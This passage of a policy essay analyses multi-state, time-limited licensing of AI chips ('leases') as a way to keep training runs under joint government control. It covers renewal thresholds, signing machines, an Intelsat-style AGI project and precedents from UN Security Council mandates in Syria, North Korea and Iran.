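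### Topping up an allowance

Petrie advises that licences should last for days, but elsewhere he assumes that each block will receive two licences a day. These are consistent if a chip renews long before its allowance runs out. The licences then have to be the right size, because each one adds to whatever allowance is left. In Chubby, by contrast, a renewal set a later expiry time.

Suppose each licence added three days of permission and a chip collected two licences a day. The chip would gain six days of permission for each day it used. After a week it would have 35 days of permission left, so it could keep working for more than a month after being refused another licence.

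The authority can avoid this by giving 72 hours at the start and 12 hours at each later renewal. If the chip runs at a steady speed, its allowance stays between 60 and 72 hours. A licence can then be up to 60 hours late without interrupting the work, but the chip also keeps running for 60 to 72 hours after the states withdraw their consent.

A late renewal reduces the reserve even if the chip never stops. If a renewal arrives 24 hours late and adds the usual 12 hours, the next one can be only 36 hours late before the chip halts. To restore the reserve, the authority has to make up the missed licences, so it needs to know how much allowance each chip has left. It would be simpler for each block to cap the allowance at 72 hours. The authority could then send larger licences, and the block would discard the excess.

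### Twenty-three thousand licences a second

To estimate the chance that two random numbers will coincide, Petrie assumes a million chips with 1,000 blocks each and two licences per block per day. That makes two billion licences a day, or about 23,000 a second. He puts the five-year total at 36 trillion, but these figures give 3.65 trillion. His total would be right for 10,000 blocks per chip. The error does not affect his conclusion, because a repeated number is extremely unlikely with either total.

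The 2024 design would need far fewer licences. With one per chip every 6.8 days, a million chips would use fewer than two a second. Even that is too many for people to consider one at a time, and the later design would need far more. An official who approved one licence every second for an eight-hour day would approve 28,800, which the later design's blocks would use up in less than a second and a half.

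Machines would therefore have to sign the requests, and governments would decide which requests the machines could sign. A government might approve a training job on a specific list of chips until a set date, and its machine would then sign every request that matched. Petrie describes a similar system for a single regulator, which could approve chips in advance and sign their requests on arrival. Chip manufacturers could deliver the licences from servers they already run, but Petrie would not let them decide who gets one, because they have commercial reasons not to refuse their customers.

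If six states had to contribute to every signature, their machines would make a total of about 139,000 contributions a second and would have to exchange messages across borders to combine them. A standard cryptographic technique would reduce the load by letting the states sign one short summary of a batch of requests. Each block would then receive a proof that its own number was in the batch, but would need some extra circuitry to check it.

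When machines sign licences automatically, the political decision is what instructions to give them, rather than whether to issue each licence. Those instructions also need to expire, or a single vote could keep a run going indefinitely. The time they last adds to the overrun.

Suppose the nine governments vote once a week on what their machines may sign, and the chips hold enough allowance to run for up to three days. Just after a vote, four governments, enough to block a renewal, change their minds. If they switch off their signing machines at once, the chips stop within three days. If they wait and vote no the following week, the machines keep signing for seven days and the chips can run for up to three more. A government that wanted the faster halt would need the right to switch off its own machine between votes, and officials who knew how to do it.

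### How close such chips are

Much of the technology is already in commercial use. CNAS notes that iPhones use on-chip mechanisms to block unauthorised applications, and that Google checks remotely whether anyone has compromised the chips in its data centres. Some companies also control hardware through licences, and Keep the Future Human cites the IBM and Intel schemes that provide computing capacity on demand, along with the remote lock on lost Apple devices. These products show that a manufacturer can lock and unlock hardware it has already sold. But CNAS cautions that companies do not usually design them to withstand a well-funded opponent with physical access to the chip.

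Estimates of the remaining work vary with how much protection the chips need. In 2024 Petrie thought engineers could produce a firmware proof of concept in three months and a sturdier version in six, and that deployment could start within a year. He thought this would probably be simpler than building the cryptocurrency mining limits that Nvidia added to some chips in 2021, because the firmware would not have to tell one kind of work from another. He called the design a best guess and said outside researchers should test it, because manufacturers would want to keep costs down and avoid inconveniencing customers.

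CNAS estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to develop a hardened security module. If they had started when the report came out, they would have finished between the middle of 2025 and the beginning of 2028. The new chips would then take roughly another four years to become widespread. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, a proposal for US policy, lists offline licensing among possible mechanisms and warns that some of them could take years to develop securely. It recommends giving companies staged deadlines. The nine-state project would also need multi-key control of training runs, for which Ansari found no prototype.

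American lawmakers have been wary of remote shutdown. According to the Center for Strategic and International Studies' *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the draft Chip Security Act avoids language that suggests mandatory kill switches. The bill prohibits any feature that could disable a chip's functions without due process, and it leaves more intrusive measures, such as slowing chips down, until after a feasibility study. A lease would be hard to fit into such a law, because a chip can stop when its licence expires even if nobody decided to disable it. An authority might have to give the owner notice and a hearing before letting a licence lapse, and licences would have to last long enough to allow for both.

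All these designs depend on the chip's resistance to tampering, and how much resistance is enough depends on who holds the chips. CNAS distinguishes settings where hardly anyone tries to get around the controls, where someone tries secretly, and where someone tries openly. It recommends making chips tamper-evident first, so that tampering leaves permanent marks, and working towards chips that nobody can tamper with. Tamper-evident chips could be enough where inspectors can visit occasionally, as they could in the nine-state project while its members cooperated.

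Such chips would be much less useful against a host government that had openly broken with the others, because it would not care whether its tampering left marks. Petrie designed his security blocks mainly against a secret private project with about a billion dollars to spend, and he treats a state that openly tries to unlock its chips as a more ambitious case. A lease could still delay such a state. Once the last allowance ran out, the chips would stay off until the state's engineers found a way to unlock them, giving the other governments time to respond.

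## A joint AI project: who must agree to each renewal

A lease on AI chips gives power to whoever signs the licences, so states that control a project together must decide how many of them have to agree to each renewal. Forethought's plan for an international AGI project specifies the members, their votes and the locks on the model in enough detail to try out the options, though it doesn't include leases.

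### The rules of Intelsat for AGI

The philosopher William MacAskill wrote the plan for Forethought and calls the project Intelsat for AGI. It is modeled on Intelsat, an international project that set up the first global communications satellite network.

Voting power in the new project would depend on equity. The United States would hold 52 percent, and the other eight founding members would hold a combined 15 percent. Another 10 percent would go to countries "in good standing", which mainly means countries that do not train the most advanced models themselves. Later members could buy the remaining 23 percent. Companies could also buy shares, but only countries could vote.

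Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions include what values the AI should follow, when to deploy a model and when to release its weights. These need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founding members (six of nine).

Neither this list nor the longer one in the plan's appendix, a draft treaty in plain English, includes training runs. The treaty does call for a responsible scaling policy, a set of safety rules for AI development, which two thirds of the votes must approve. Members could use that policy to require renewals. Without such a rule, the United States could decide alone whether to start or continue a run. The other founders could refuse to unlock an earlier model's weights, but that would help them only before the run began.

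Deployment has the opposite problem. If withdrawing a model counts as a major decision, as launching one does, ending a service would take as much agreement as starting it. The United States alone, or any four founding members together, could then keep a model running by blocking its withdrawal.

The kill switches might change this, but the plan leaves unclear whether each government could use one alone or several would have to act together. It describes them as switches "which leadership from all founding members have access to". If all nine governments had to agree, a switch would not guard against the United States, which could refuse. The draft treaty has no provision for kill switches or for the keys to the weights. An earlier proposal for a multinational AGI consortium, *Taking control* (2023), also relied on a kill switch.

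### How many states it takes to stop a run

The table applies five rules to the hypothetical nine-state project, counting each state equally and using a threshold of six.

| Rule | States needed to stop the run | States needed to keep it going |
|---|---|---|
| Six must approve the start | Four, before it begins | Six, to begin it |
| One-off approval, after the start | No number of refusals is enough | None |
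| Stop order by a vote of six | Six | Four, to defeat the vote |
| Kill switch held by each state | One | All nine |
| Lease renewed by six | Four, at any renewal | Six, at every renewal |

If k of n states must sign a renewal, n − k + 1 refusals block it. With nine states and six required signatures, that is four refusals. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes time-limited "operating licences". For example, a chip might need one for very large training runs, and the authorities would grant it only after an audit. These licences could follow several versions of the signing rule. In one version, any one government's signature is enough, so all nine would have to refuse to stop a run. If a majority had to sign, five refusals would stop it, and if all had to sign, one would.

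If at least six states want the run to continue, it continues under both the lease and the stop vote, and if at least six want it to stop, it stops under both. The rules differ when four or five states want to continue. The run then continues under the stop vote, because too few states oppose it to pass a stop order, but ends under the lease, because too few support it to renew.

Stop orders and leases also differ when governments are undecided. Suppose a safety test in the third week gives a worrying result. Three states want to end the run, three want to finish it and three are undecided. To pass a stop order, the opponents must win over all three undecided states. To renew a lease, the supporters must win over all three. If those states stay undecided, the run continues under the first system because no stop order passes, but ends under the second because the lease expires.

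Under a lease, delay therefore helps those who want to stop the run rather than those who want to continue it. Where stopping takes a vote, supporters of the run can dispute the evidence, ask for another test or postpone the meeting while the model gets closer to completion. Opponents can use the same tactics to delay a renewal until the lease expires, so supporters must get the meeting held and the questions answered in time.

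If renewal needed two thirds of the votes, weighted by equity, the United States could block it alone, because everyone else together holds only 48 percent. To pass it, the United States would need almost 15 percentage points from the others.

The draft treaty might remove even that need for allies. It requires two thirds of the vote share for major decisions but leaves out the second condition, the agreement of six founding members. It also does not specify how to count shares held by companies, which have no votes. If companies bought the whole 23 percent on sale and those shares were excluded from the total, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5 percent, and could renew any lease without allies. For the lease to restrain the project's largest member, renewal would also have to require the agreement of a minimum number of states.

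### What a state can get for its signature

Sastry and colleagues describe multi-key control of training as a system of digital "votes" and "vetoes", and they are uneasy about the vetoes. Such a system spreads power because nobody can start a dangerous run alone, but it could also give enormous power to every party that can block an advance. They point out that well-meant efforts to give many people a veto have held up desirable projects, including some that served the goals behind the veto.

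Leases make this worry more serious because they give governments more chances to refuse. In the earlier example of a 116-day training run with a renewal vote every three weeks, governments would vote once to start the run and five more times to keep it going. A group of four could ask for something at each vote, such as cheaper access to the finished model or a new data centre on its territory. Its bargaining position would probably improve as the run went on, since the others would have spent more money and be closer to a result. States already bargain over United Nations mandates that end unless they are renewed.

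The United States would have particular reason to object. If the eight smaller founders split their 15 percent equally, four of them would own 7.5 percent of the project. Those four could stop a run even though the United States had put up more than half the money and supplied half the data centres. MacAskill gives the United States control over most decisions because he thinks this makes the project more feasible. He also thinks that being able to pause for even a few months at a time could be hugely valuable, and he would accept AGI arriving earlier in return for more control over its development, including the ability to stop and start. A lease would provide that ability, but the United States would have to share it with four smaller states.

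One compromise is to require less support for a renewal than for the initial approval. Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026), in *Resourced Authority*, use this rule in a mathematical model of how people affected by an AI agent could decide, one period at a time, whether it may keep running. Supporters must outweigh objectors by a set margin for the agent to start, and by a smaller margin for it to continue. The gap between the two margins prevents the agent from switching on and off whenever opinion shifts slightly.

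The nine states could likewise require six signatures to start a run and five to renew it, so that five refusals would stop it. With a renewal threshold of four, stopping it would take six refusals, the same number as a stop vote. But the run would still end if nobody signed, while a stop vote would let it continue by default. The states can therefore set the number of opponents needed to stop a run without changing what happens when governments fail to act. The drawback is that a low renewal threshold lets a minority keep the run going. With a threshold of four, the United States and three allies could continue it against the wishes of the other five states.

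Chandra and colleagues also change how votes are weighted. People pay to support or oppose the agent, and each side's strength is the square of the sum of the square roots of its payments:

strength = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₘ)²

Five supporters who pay 4 each have a strength of (5 × 2)², or 100. One objector who pays 36 has a strength of only 36, despite paying more than all the supporters together. The formula therefore favors broad support over wealth. If the founders of Intelsat for AGI used it with their equity as the payments, and the eight smaller founders had equal shares, those eight would have a strength of 120 against 52 for the United States. The United States would seem to have little reason to agree to that.

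Chandra and colleagues designed their system for agents that do things like allocate the resources of a city's power grid, not for AGI. People can reverse the damage from a bad decision by such an agent. The system does not cover catastrophic and irreversible harm, for which Chandra and colleagues want a certified safety limit that no amount of support can override. The nine states could similarly agree that their signing machines will reject any run that has failed a set safety test, even if all nine governments want to continue.

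Limiting what a refusal shuts down would also weaken the veto. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests that a chip without a current licence could fall back to a "baseline ruleset", a short list of uses that are always allowed. The list might include computing on small groups of chips, or running models that the authorities had already approved as safe. Four states could then halt a training run without shutting down every other service on the same chips. But the authorities could not reliably force owners to update the baseline, so a mistake in it might be permanent, and a model that everyone first considered safe could turn out to be dangerous.

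Updates to the chip's firmware should need at least as many signatures as licence renewals. In that proposal, chips might have to install new firmware every three months or stop working, and the new firmware could change the rules they enforce. If five states could approve an update but renewal took six, the five could use an update to lower the renewal threshold.

### Monthly mandates and hourly heartbeats

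The nine states would have to renew permission at two levels, because governments can't vote as often as the chips need licences. Every few weeks, the states would vote on a mandate, which would allow a particular run to continue until a set date. While the mandate lasted, their machines would send heartbeats, the regular signals that renew the chips' licences.

*Resourced Authority* separates slow work from fast work in much the same way. In the slow loop, people decide once per period whether the agent may run, and the holders of the signing key then issue a licence with a computing budget and an end date. In the fast loop, the chip deducts the computing for each request from this budget. Chandra and colleagues insist that the fast loop should never depend on reaching the people in the slow one, so that a broken connection does not interrupt the agent mid-period.

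In their design, one licence covers a whole period. People who change their minds halfway through have to wait for the next decision. The nine states could avoid the wait by putting signing machines between the vote and the chips:

1. The governments vote on a 28-day mandate. It names the training job and the chips, and sets a limit on the computing they may use.
2. Each government that agrees enters the mandate into its own signing machine.
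3. Every hour, the data centre asks for a new licence. Each machine checks the request against the mandate and, if they match, contributes its part of the signature.
4. If at least six machines contribute, the chips receive a licence for 13 hours, which replaces the previous one.
5. After 21 days, the governments vote on the next mandate. If fewer than six agree, the machines stop signing when the current mandate ends.

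The earlier formulas apply at each level. The mandate lasts 28 days and comes up for renewal after 21, so a government has seven days of slack if its cabinet has just fallen or its minister is ill. If the states use only their votes to withdraw consent, the run continues for another seven to 28 days. The heartbeats work like the 13-hour lease in the earlier example, with 12 hours of slack, so the run stops 12 to 13 hours after four governments switch off their signing machines. These figures hold only if no licence can outlast the mandate. Otherwise, a licence issued in the mandate's last hour could keep the run going for up to 13 hours after the mandate expires.

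This gives the governments a week's leeway for slow decisions without making them wait weeks for an urgent halt. To halt the project quickly, a government has to switch off its machine, because a government that merely fails to decide keeps contributing until the mandate ends. Switching off the machine has an advantage over sending a stop order. The machine is in the government's own building, so the data centre's operator can't block the action.

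A vote in the third week also gives everyone notice if renewal is in doubt. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* recommends early renewal for this reason, in a scheme where states commit their own chips to certain rules for a fixed time. If a state fails to renew on time, the others learn, while its old commitment still binds it, that it may be about to leave. In the nine-state project, a failed vote on day 21 would leave a week in which to negotiate, save the model and prepare the chips for other work.

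Sastry and colleagues note that governments with a vote or a veto need to know the relevant features of a run, some of which may be trade secrets. They suggest research into zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. For example, a developer might prove that a run stayed within its computing limit. Before a run starts, governments can judge only the plan, but at a renewal they can also ask for test results from the partly trained model.

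Under MacAskill's plan, a company would develop the AI, so it would hold most of this evidence. The mandate should require the company to report several days before each vote. If it reported late, it would risk losing permission to continue, which it would not risk under a one-off approval.

### When a heartbeat shows consent

An hourly signature from a government's machine may show only that the machine is switched on, not that the government still agrees. Suppose the company running the data centre also kept all nine governments' signing machines there, to make the signatures faster and more reliable. If a government changed its mind, it would have to ask the company to switch its machine off, and that request would be a stop order, with all the usual weaknesses. The chips would keep receiving valid licences with all nine signatures, even if several governments wanted the run to end.

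A heartbeat is evidence of consent only if the government could have withheld it. The machine that sends it must therefore be under that government's physical control, and an official must have the authority to switch it off without asking the other members. No copy of the key share can exist elsewhere, or someone could keep signing with it after the machine is switched off. Chandra and colleagues make the strong claim that whoever holds the signing key is the governing authority, regardless of the voting rules.

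Officials should also practise switching off their signing machines. If a government has never done it, nobody knows whether the official on duty would be willing to do it, or whether a forgotten backup machine would keep signing. With nine machines and a threshold of six, the states could test one machine at a time during a real run without interrupting it.

The three spare machines also cover breakdowns, but each government that withdraws uses up one. The table shows how often too few machines would be working to produce a licence if each were out of service 1 percent of the time and breakdowns were unrelated.

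| States that have switched off | Machines left | Chance that fewer than six are working |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nine | About 1 in 830,000 |
| One | Eight | About 1 in 19,000 |
| Two | Seven | About 1 in 490 |
| Three | Six | About 1 in 17 |

Three opponents can't stop the run alone, but they can make it fragile. Once they switch off their machines, every remaining machine is essential, and with hourly heartbeats the chips would miss a licence about every 17 hours on average. Most of these failures would do no harm, because the chips have 12 hours of slack. A longer breakdown would stop the run, even though six governments still supported it. Real breakdowns would also be less independent than the calculation assumes. If all nine states used the same software, a faulty update could disable all their machines at once.

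### Pause orders in a US-Chinese agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out an illustrative treaty that relies on orders instead of renewals. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation that wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence. The treaty is written for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Smaller runs would need neither.

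A developer would report a medium-sized run to the treaty's agency before starting. If the agency did not reply within 30 days, the developer could go ahead, unless the agency had said it needed more time. During the run, the agency could ask for copies of the partly trained model. If monitoring revealed worrying abilities or behaviour, the agency could order a pause until it considered the run safe. It could also pause a whole class of runs.

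The effect of the agency's silence therefore depends on the stage. If the agency does not respond within 30 days, the run may start, and if it says nothing during the run, training continues. But a pause order has no end date, so the run stays stopped until the developer persuades the agency to act. An expired lease, by contrast, stops the run even if no one has found a fault, so the run's supporters have to make their case again at every renewal.

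For short runs, an order is more useful than a monthly mandate. At the rate that Keep the Future Human gives for 1,000 H100 chips, the largest run allowed under the treaty would take about 12 days, or somewhat longer in practice. A 28-day mandate would still be in force when the run finished, and the agency would not have to gather votes from six governments during the run.

The weakness of an order to halt is that somebody must obey it. Scher and colleagues would give inspectors continuing physical access to the chips, at least at first, so the agency would quickly find out if a developer ignored the order. The inspectors could not force a government to comply, but the other members could respond. That may be enough for a treaty meant to prevent large runs, in which each of the two leading powers can watch the other. The nine-state project would carry out very large runs on purpose, with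 half its chips in one member's territory, so it would have a greater need for a halt that did not depend on the host. It could still let an inspector order a pause of a few days to give the governments time to decide whether to switch off their machines.

### A state that does not answer

Ansari found no prototype of multi-key control and raises several open questions about it: how to handle an unresponsive signatory, how to manage the keys, who should choose the signatories, and how much delay the signatures would add. Of these, delay matters least for a lease with 12 hours of slack, since even a signature that took several minutes would arrive in time.

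The states could treat a missing answer in three ways. The first is to count it as consent, as the MIRI treaty does when its agency fails to reply to a report. This would prevent accidental expiry, but it would defeat the purpose of the lease, and an operator could keep a run going by cutting the links to governments that opposed it.

They could instead leave the silent state out of the count and require two thirds of those that remain. This seems fair to the supporters, who could otherwise lose the vote because of another state's broken equipment. With eight states left, the threshold would still be six, because two thirds of eight is more than five. With seven it would fall to five, and with six to four. A host government that cut off three opponents would therefore need only three allies to renew the lease, instead of five.

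The remaining choice is to count silence as a refusal. The host would then gain nothing by cutting off opponents, because it would still need six signatures. But somebody who wanted to stop the run could disable four signing machines and wait for the last licence to expire. Spare machines in different places would make this harder, provided each government controlled all its own machines and could switch them off together.

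If a project's members fear a takeover by its host, counting silence as refusal is the safest of the three rules, though it leads to the most accidental stops. The states could find out how many to expect before building any new chips. Nine ministries could each run a signing machine for a year and issue hourly licences to an ordinary server, with real votes on each mandate. The record would show how often a signature was missing, how long it took to find the responsible official, and whether each government could switch off its own machine.

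## United Nations mandates that end unless they are renewed

The United Nations Security Council gives many of its decisions an end date, so a mission, an inspection panel or an aid route must stop unless the members vote to extend it. The Council's records show how governments behave when an activity will end if they fail to agree. Its voting rule differs from the one in the hypothetical nine-state project. A resolution needs votes in favour from nine of the fifteen members, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it with a vote against, but not by abstaining.

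### The veto and the reverse veto

The Council can normally end a measure that has no end date only by passing another resolution, which any permanent member can veto. A single permanent member can therefore keep the measure in force against the wishes of the other fourteen members. *Ending Security Council Resolutions* (Galbraith 2015) calls this the "reverse veto", a term from a 1993 article by the legal scholar David Caron.

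The sanctions the Council imposed on Iraq in 1990, after Iraq invaded Kuwait, had no end date. After the Gulf War, the United States used its reverse veto to prevent the Council from easing them. The reverse veto also protected the resolutions about the war itself from repeal, and the United States later cited those resolutions as a legal justification for its second war against Iraq. Galbraith calls that reading of the resolutions extremely controversial.

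An end date reverses the effect of the veto, because one permanent member can then end a measure by vetoing its renewal. In 2001, the Security Council limited certain sanctions on Liberia to one year and indicated that any extension would take account of Liberia's compliance. Caron had proposed instead that a resolution set its own voting rule for ending it, such as a large majority with no vetoes.

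Galbraith argues that reluctant members are more likely to let a measure pass if they know it can end. The realistic alternative to a renewable mandate may therefore be no mandate, rather than a permanent one.

### Nine years of aid to Syria

By 2014 the Syrian government had lost control of large areas, and many Security Council members did not trust it to share aid fairly with the people there. On 14 July the Council unanimously allowed UN agencies and their partners to bring aid across the border without the government's consent, as long as they notified it. They could use the Bab al-Salam and Bab al-Hawa crossings from Turkey, Al Yarubiyah from Iraq and Al-Ramtha from Jordan. *Six Days, Five Resolutions, One Border Crossing* (2020), by Security Council Report, an organisation that follows the Council's work, traces the renewals of this authorization up to 2020.

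| Renewal | Crossings | Length | Votes for, against, abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2014, 2015 and 2016 | Four | One year each | Unanimous |
| December 2017 | Four | One year | 12, 0, 3 |
| December 2018 | Four | One year | 13, 0, 2 |
| 10 January 2020 | Two | Six months | 11, 0, 4 |
| 11 July 2020 | One | One year | 12, 0, 3 |

The first serious dispute came on 20 December 2019, when the Council rejected two competing drafts. The mandate had three weeks left, and in that time the members agreed on a smaller one. The United States and the United Kingdom abstained because they thought the new mandate allowed too little aid.

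In July 2020, Council members left themselves less time. Negotiations began on 16 June, but the first draft did not reach a vote until the final week. Because of the pandemic, members were voting in writing over 24 hours, so replacing a failed draft was slow. Russia and China vetoed a draft that kept both remaining crossings open for a year, then another that kept them open for six months. Two Russian drafts, which kept only Bab al-Hawa open, got four votes each. The mandate expired at midnight on Friday 10 July, and the Council's president announced an agreement at 5:30 PM on Saturday.

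The agreement closed Bab al-Salam. Aid that had gone through it to northern Aleppo now had to enter at Bab al-Hawa, travel further and cross the lines between the warring sides. The United Nations (2020) reported that the available roads were few, congested, in poor condition and not always open.

The Council renewed the authorization for the last crossing in July 2021, July 2022 and January 2023. By the summer of 2023, trucks were carrying supplies for some 2.7 million people a month, according to UN News' *Security Council fails to reach consensus on Syria aid lifeline*. According to Security Council Report's *The Demise of the Syria Cross-border Aid Mechanism* (2023), Switzerland and Brazil, which were responsible for drafting the text, circulated a twelve-month renewal on 29 June, eleven days before the deadline. Russia wanted six months, and several elected members suggested nine.

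On the last day, the United Arab Emirates relayed a proposal from Russia and Syria for a six-month renewal, plus another three months if the Syrian government agreed in writing. The total came close to nine months, but Syria would have controlled the last three, and the Council had set up the system so that aid would not depend on Syria's consent. Switzerland and Brazil left the proposal out because they thought most members would object.

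The mandate expired that night. The next day, 11 July, thirteen members voted for a nine-month renewal, China abstained and Russia vetoed the draft. Russia's six-month version got two votes. Many diplomats had expected the system to end at some point, but they were surprised by how abruptly it did, because Russia's earlier vetoes had led to new drafts and eventually to a deal.

### What stopped and what carried on

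Two days after the veto, Syria gave the UN permission to use Bab al-Hawa for six months. The UN's humanitarian office, OCHA, accepted that this could be a lawful basis for deliveries but objected to the conditions. Syria wanted the UN to avoid any contact with groups it called terrorist. It also wanted the Red Cross and the Syrian Arab Red Crescent to supervise distribution, although neither was present in the north-west. OCHA was still negotiating at the end of July. Bab al-Salam and a third Turkish crossing were open under permission Syria had first given after the February earthquake and had extended until mid-August.

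The end of the mandate interrupted deliveries through the main crossing and made the UN dependent on the government it had been able to bypass. The mandate of the UN monitors who checked shipments at Bab al-Hawa expired at the same time, which left donor countries worried that someone might divert or loot the aid. The members disagreed about what else had ended. Russia argued that all the earlier provisions had lapsed, including the UN's duty to report on Syria, while others thought that only the permission to use the crossing had expired.

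A similar split occurred over North Korea. A panel of experts monitored UN sanctions on the country under a mandate that the Council renewed every year. In March 2024 the Council postponed its vote by six days to allow more negotiation (Security Council Report, *DPRK (North Korea): Vote on Panel of Experts Mandate Renewal*, 2024), but the text did not change. On 28 March thirteen members voted for another year, China abstained and Russia vetoed the renewal. Western governments accused Russia of trying to avoid scrutiny of its arms purchases from North Korea, according to Lederer's *Russian veto effectively ends the UN panel that monitors North Korea*.

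The panel still had a month left, and NK News reported that members kept negotiating, including over a Russian offer to extend the panel on Russia's terms, but they failed to agree and the panel disbanded at the end of April. The sanctions remained in force (*Mandate to monitor North Korean sanctions lapses*, Independent on Saturday, 2024). Russia could end the monitoring alone because the panel's mandate had an end date, but repealing the sanctions would take a new resolution, which Russia could not pass by itself.

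Vetoes on renewal have ended whole missions too. China ended a UN force in Macedonia this way in 1999. Russia's veto on 15 June 2009 (Security Council Report, *The Veto*, 2015) ended an observer mission in Georgia.

If the nine states gave the training run's authorization and the inspectors' mandate the same end date, the inspectors could lose access on the day the run had to stop, when the other governments would most need to know whether it had stopped. The inspectors' mandate should therefore last longer than the run's authorization, and ending the mandate should require a separate vote.

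### Concessions at each renewal

The Syrian case seems to confirm the fear that regular renewals let members demand something each time. The number of crossings fell from four to two and then to one. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Russia Uses Aid Deliveries to Syria to Avenge ‘Libyan Deception’* identified two Russian demands in July 2020: the closure of Bab al-Salam, and monthly UN reports on how Western sanctions affected conditions in Syria. Russia got only the first. After the 2021 renewal, an unnamed Council member said that "every country got something it wanted in the end" (Security Council Report, *August 2021 Monthly Forecast*, 2021).

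The votes in July 2020 show how strongly the deadline pressured the members who wanted the aid to continue. On Friday evening, seven of them voted against a Russian draft that would have kept only Bab al-Hawa open for twelve months. On Saturday, after the mandate had expired, six of those seven voted for a text with the same crossing and the same length. They kept out the request for a report on sanctions but gave up the second crossing.

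There is also evidence against the objection. The first three renewals passed unanimously with all four crossings intact, so an end date does not by itself lead to concessions. Russia also said that it had always considered the system temporary and wanted to close the crossings gradually, so to that extent closing one was its position on the question before the Council. The sanctions report looks more like something Russia demanded in exchange for its vote, because the UN could deliver aid without the report.

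One purpose of requiring renewal is to influence how an activity is carried out. Galbraith points out that people working under a mandate that will expire have a reason to heed the concerns of every permanent member. The developer in the nine-state project would have the same reason to heed a government's request, whether it was for another safety test or for a favour.

Russia's bargaining power came from its veto as well as from the deadline. The nine-state project would require six votes, or two thirds, which is equivalent to ten votes in the fifteen-member Security Council. The second two-crossing draft of July 2020, the nine-month draft of 2023 and the North Korean renewal each got thirteen votes, so all three would have passed at that threshold if there had been no vetoes. Some members might have voted differently if their votes had been decisive, but the record is mainly evidence about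 renewals that one state can block. In the nine-state project, it would take four states to block a renewal, unless votes depended on equity. In that case, the United States would be in much the same position as Russia.

### The snapback clause for Iran

In July 2015 Iran agreed with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The governments most worried about Iranian cheating could not count on restoring the UN Security Council's sanctions if Iran broke the deal, because that would require a new resolution, which another permanent member could veto.

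The negotiators solved this by changing what the Council would vote on. Under resolution 2231, the procedure known as snapback worked as follows:

1. A country that was party to the deal told the Council that it believed another party was failing significantly to keep its commitments.
2. The Council then had 30 days to vote on a resolution to continue the sanctions relief.
3. If no such resolution passed, the six earlier sanctions resolutions applied again at midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day.
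4. The country that had complained could stop the process by withdrawing its notice before then.

The relief continued without renewal until someone complained. A complaint turned it into a 30-day lease, which any permanent member could end by vetoing the renewal. The table compares this with the other arrangements.

| Arrangement | If the Council passes nothing | What one permanent member can do alone |
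|---|---|---|
| Measure with no end date (sanctions on Iraq) | It continues | Keep it going |
| Measure with an end date (aid to Syria) | It ends | End it |
| Iran's sanctions relief, before a complaint | It continues | Start the 30 days, if it is a party to the deal |
| Iran's sanctions relief, after a complaint | It ends | End it |

France, Germany and the United Kingdom started the 30-day period on 28 August 2025, arguing that Iran had exceeded the deal's limits and restricted international inspections. On 19 September the Council voted on whether to continue the sanctions relief. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief* records four votes in favour, nine against and two abstentions. The resolution was five votes short of passing, so no veto was needed to block it. The sanctions returned on the evening of 27 September.

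The clause worked as intended, but whether the three countries had used it properly remained in dispute. CGTN (2025), a Chinese state broadcaster, reported the objection that they had bypassed the deal's dispute procedure, which allows 35 days for talks. The British representative replied that the resolution required only a notice to the Council. Ten years earlier, Galbraith had pointed out that the deal called for the dispute procedure first, while the 30 days in the resolution began with the notice. Russia's representative told the Council that there had been no snapback, and Iran's foreign minister called any attempt to revive the sanctions "null and void". A government that takes this view may not enforce the sanctions.

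The clause was due to expire with Resolution 2231 on 18 October 2025, after which the old sanctions could not return. To complete the 30 days in time, the three countries had to give notice by 18 September. The United Kingdom said it had offered to extend the resolution if Iran resumed cooperation with inspectors, addressed concerns about its uranium and returned seriously to negotiations. Iran didn't meet these conditions, and the three countries would have lost their power to act if they had waited. An expiry date on an emergency power can lead its holders to use it sooner than they otherwise would.

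The nine states could adopt a version of snapback for training runs. A mandate would cover the whole run, but if a state objected, the run would end after seven days unless six states voted to continue it. If no state objected, the 116-day run in the earlier example would need no further votes instead of five. States would vote on a fixed question, with no text to amend, although they could still bargain over the vote in private.

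Galbraith identifies three choices in such a clause: who can trigger it, on what grounds, and how long it takes to work. She thinks letting one state trigger it was justified in the Iran deal despite the drawbacks, but she would usually require the support of more states. The notice period also creates a risk. She imagines a mandate for military force that ends 60 days after an objection, and suggests that the countries using force might step up their attacks to finish in time. A developer with seven days left could likewise bring in more chips and train faster, unless the mandate also limited the amount of computing.

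Snapback also has the same weakness as a stop order, because the run continues if no objection arrives. It could replace some of the scheduled votes, but not the chips' regular licences.

### Short extensions to allow more talks

A short extension, often called a technical rollover, keeps a mandate going on the same terms while members negotiate. On 26 September 2025, the day before the sanctions on Iran returned, Russia and China proposed extending resolution 2231 for six months. The proposal failed, again by four votes to nine with two abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*.

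Supporters wanted time for diplomacy. Pakistan's representative called it a "critically important prerequisite" for progress, and China's said the proposal did not take sides. Several opponents said they also wanted negotiations, but that Iran would get the extra time without having to do anything in return. Denmark objected that the draft did not call for full cooperation with inspectors, and Slovenia wanted precise conditions. Guyana abstained and doubted that more time would be enough.

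In 2023 it was Russia that refused, when its ambassador ruled out a technical rollover of any length before the final vote on aid to Syria, The New Arab reported. In both cases, the states that expected to gain from the deadline had no reason to postpone it.

Since a short extension needs the same votes as a long one, it helps mainly when members are undecided or the text isn't ready. The nine states could make short extensions easier by agreeing in advance on a lower threshold, which might let five signatures extend a mandate once, by seven days. But this could lengthen the overrun by as much as a week, and four opponents could no longer stop the run on the original date. The states would also need to forbid a second extension, or five of them could keep the run going a week at a time.

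### When a chip enforces the deadline

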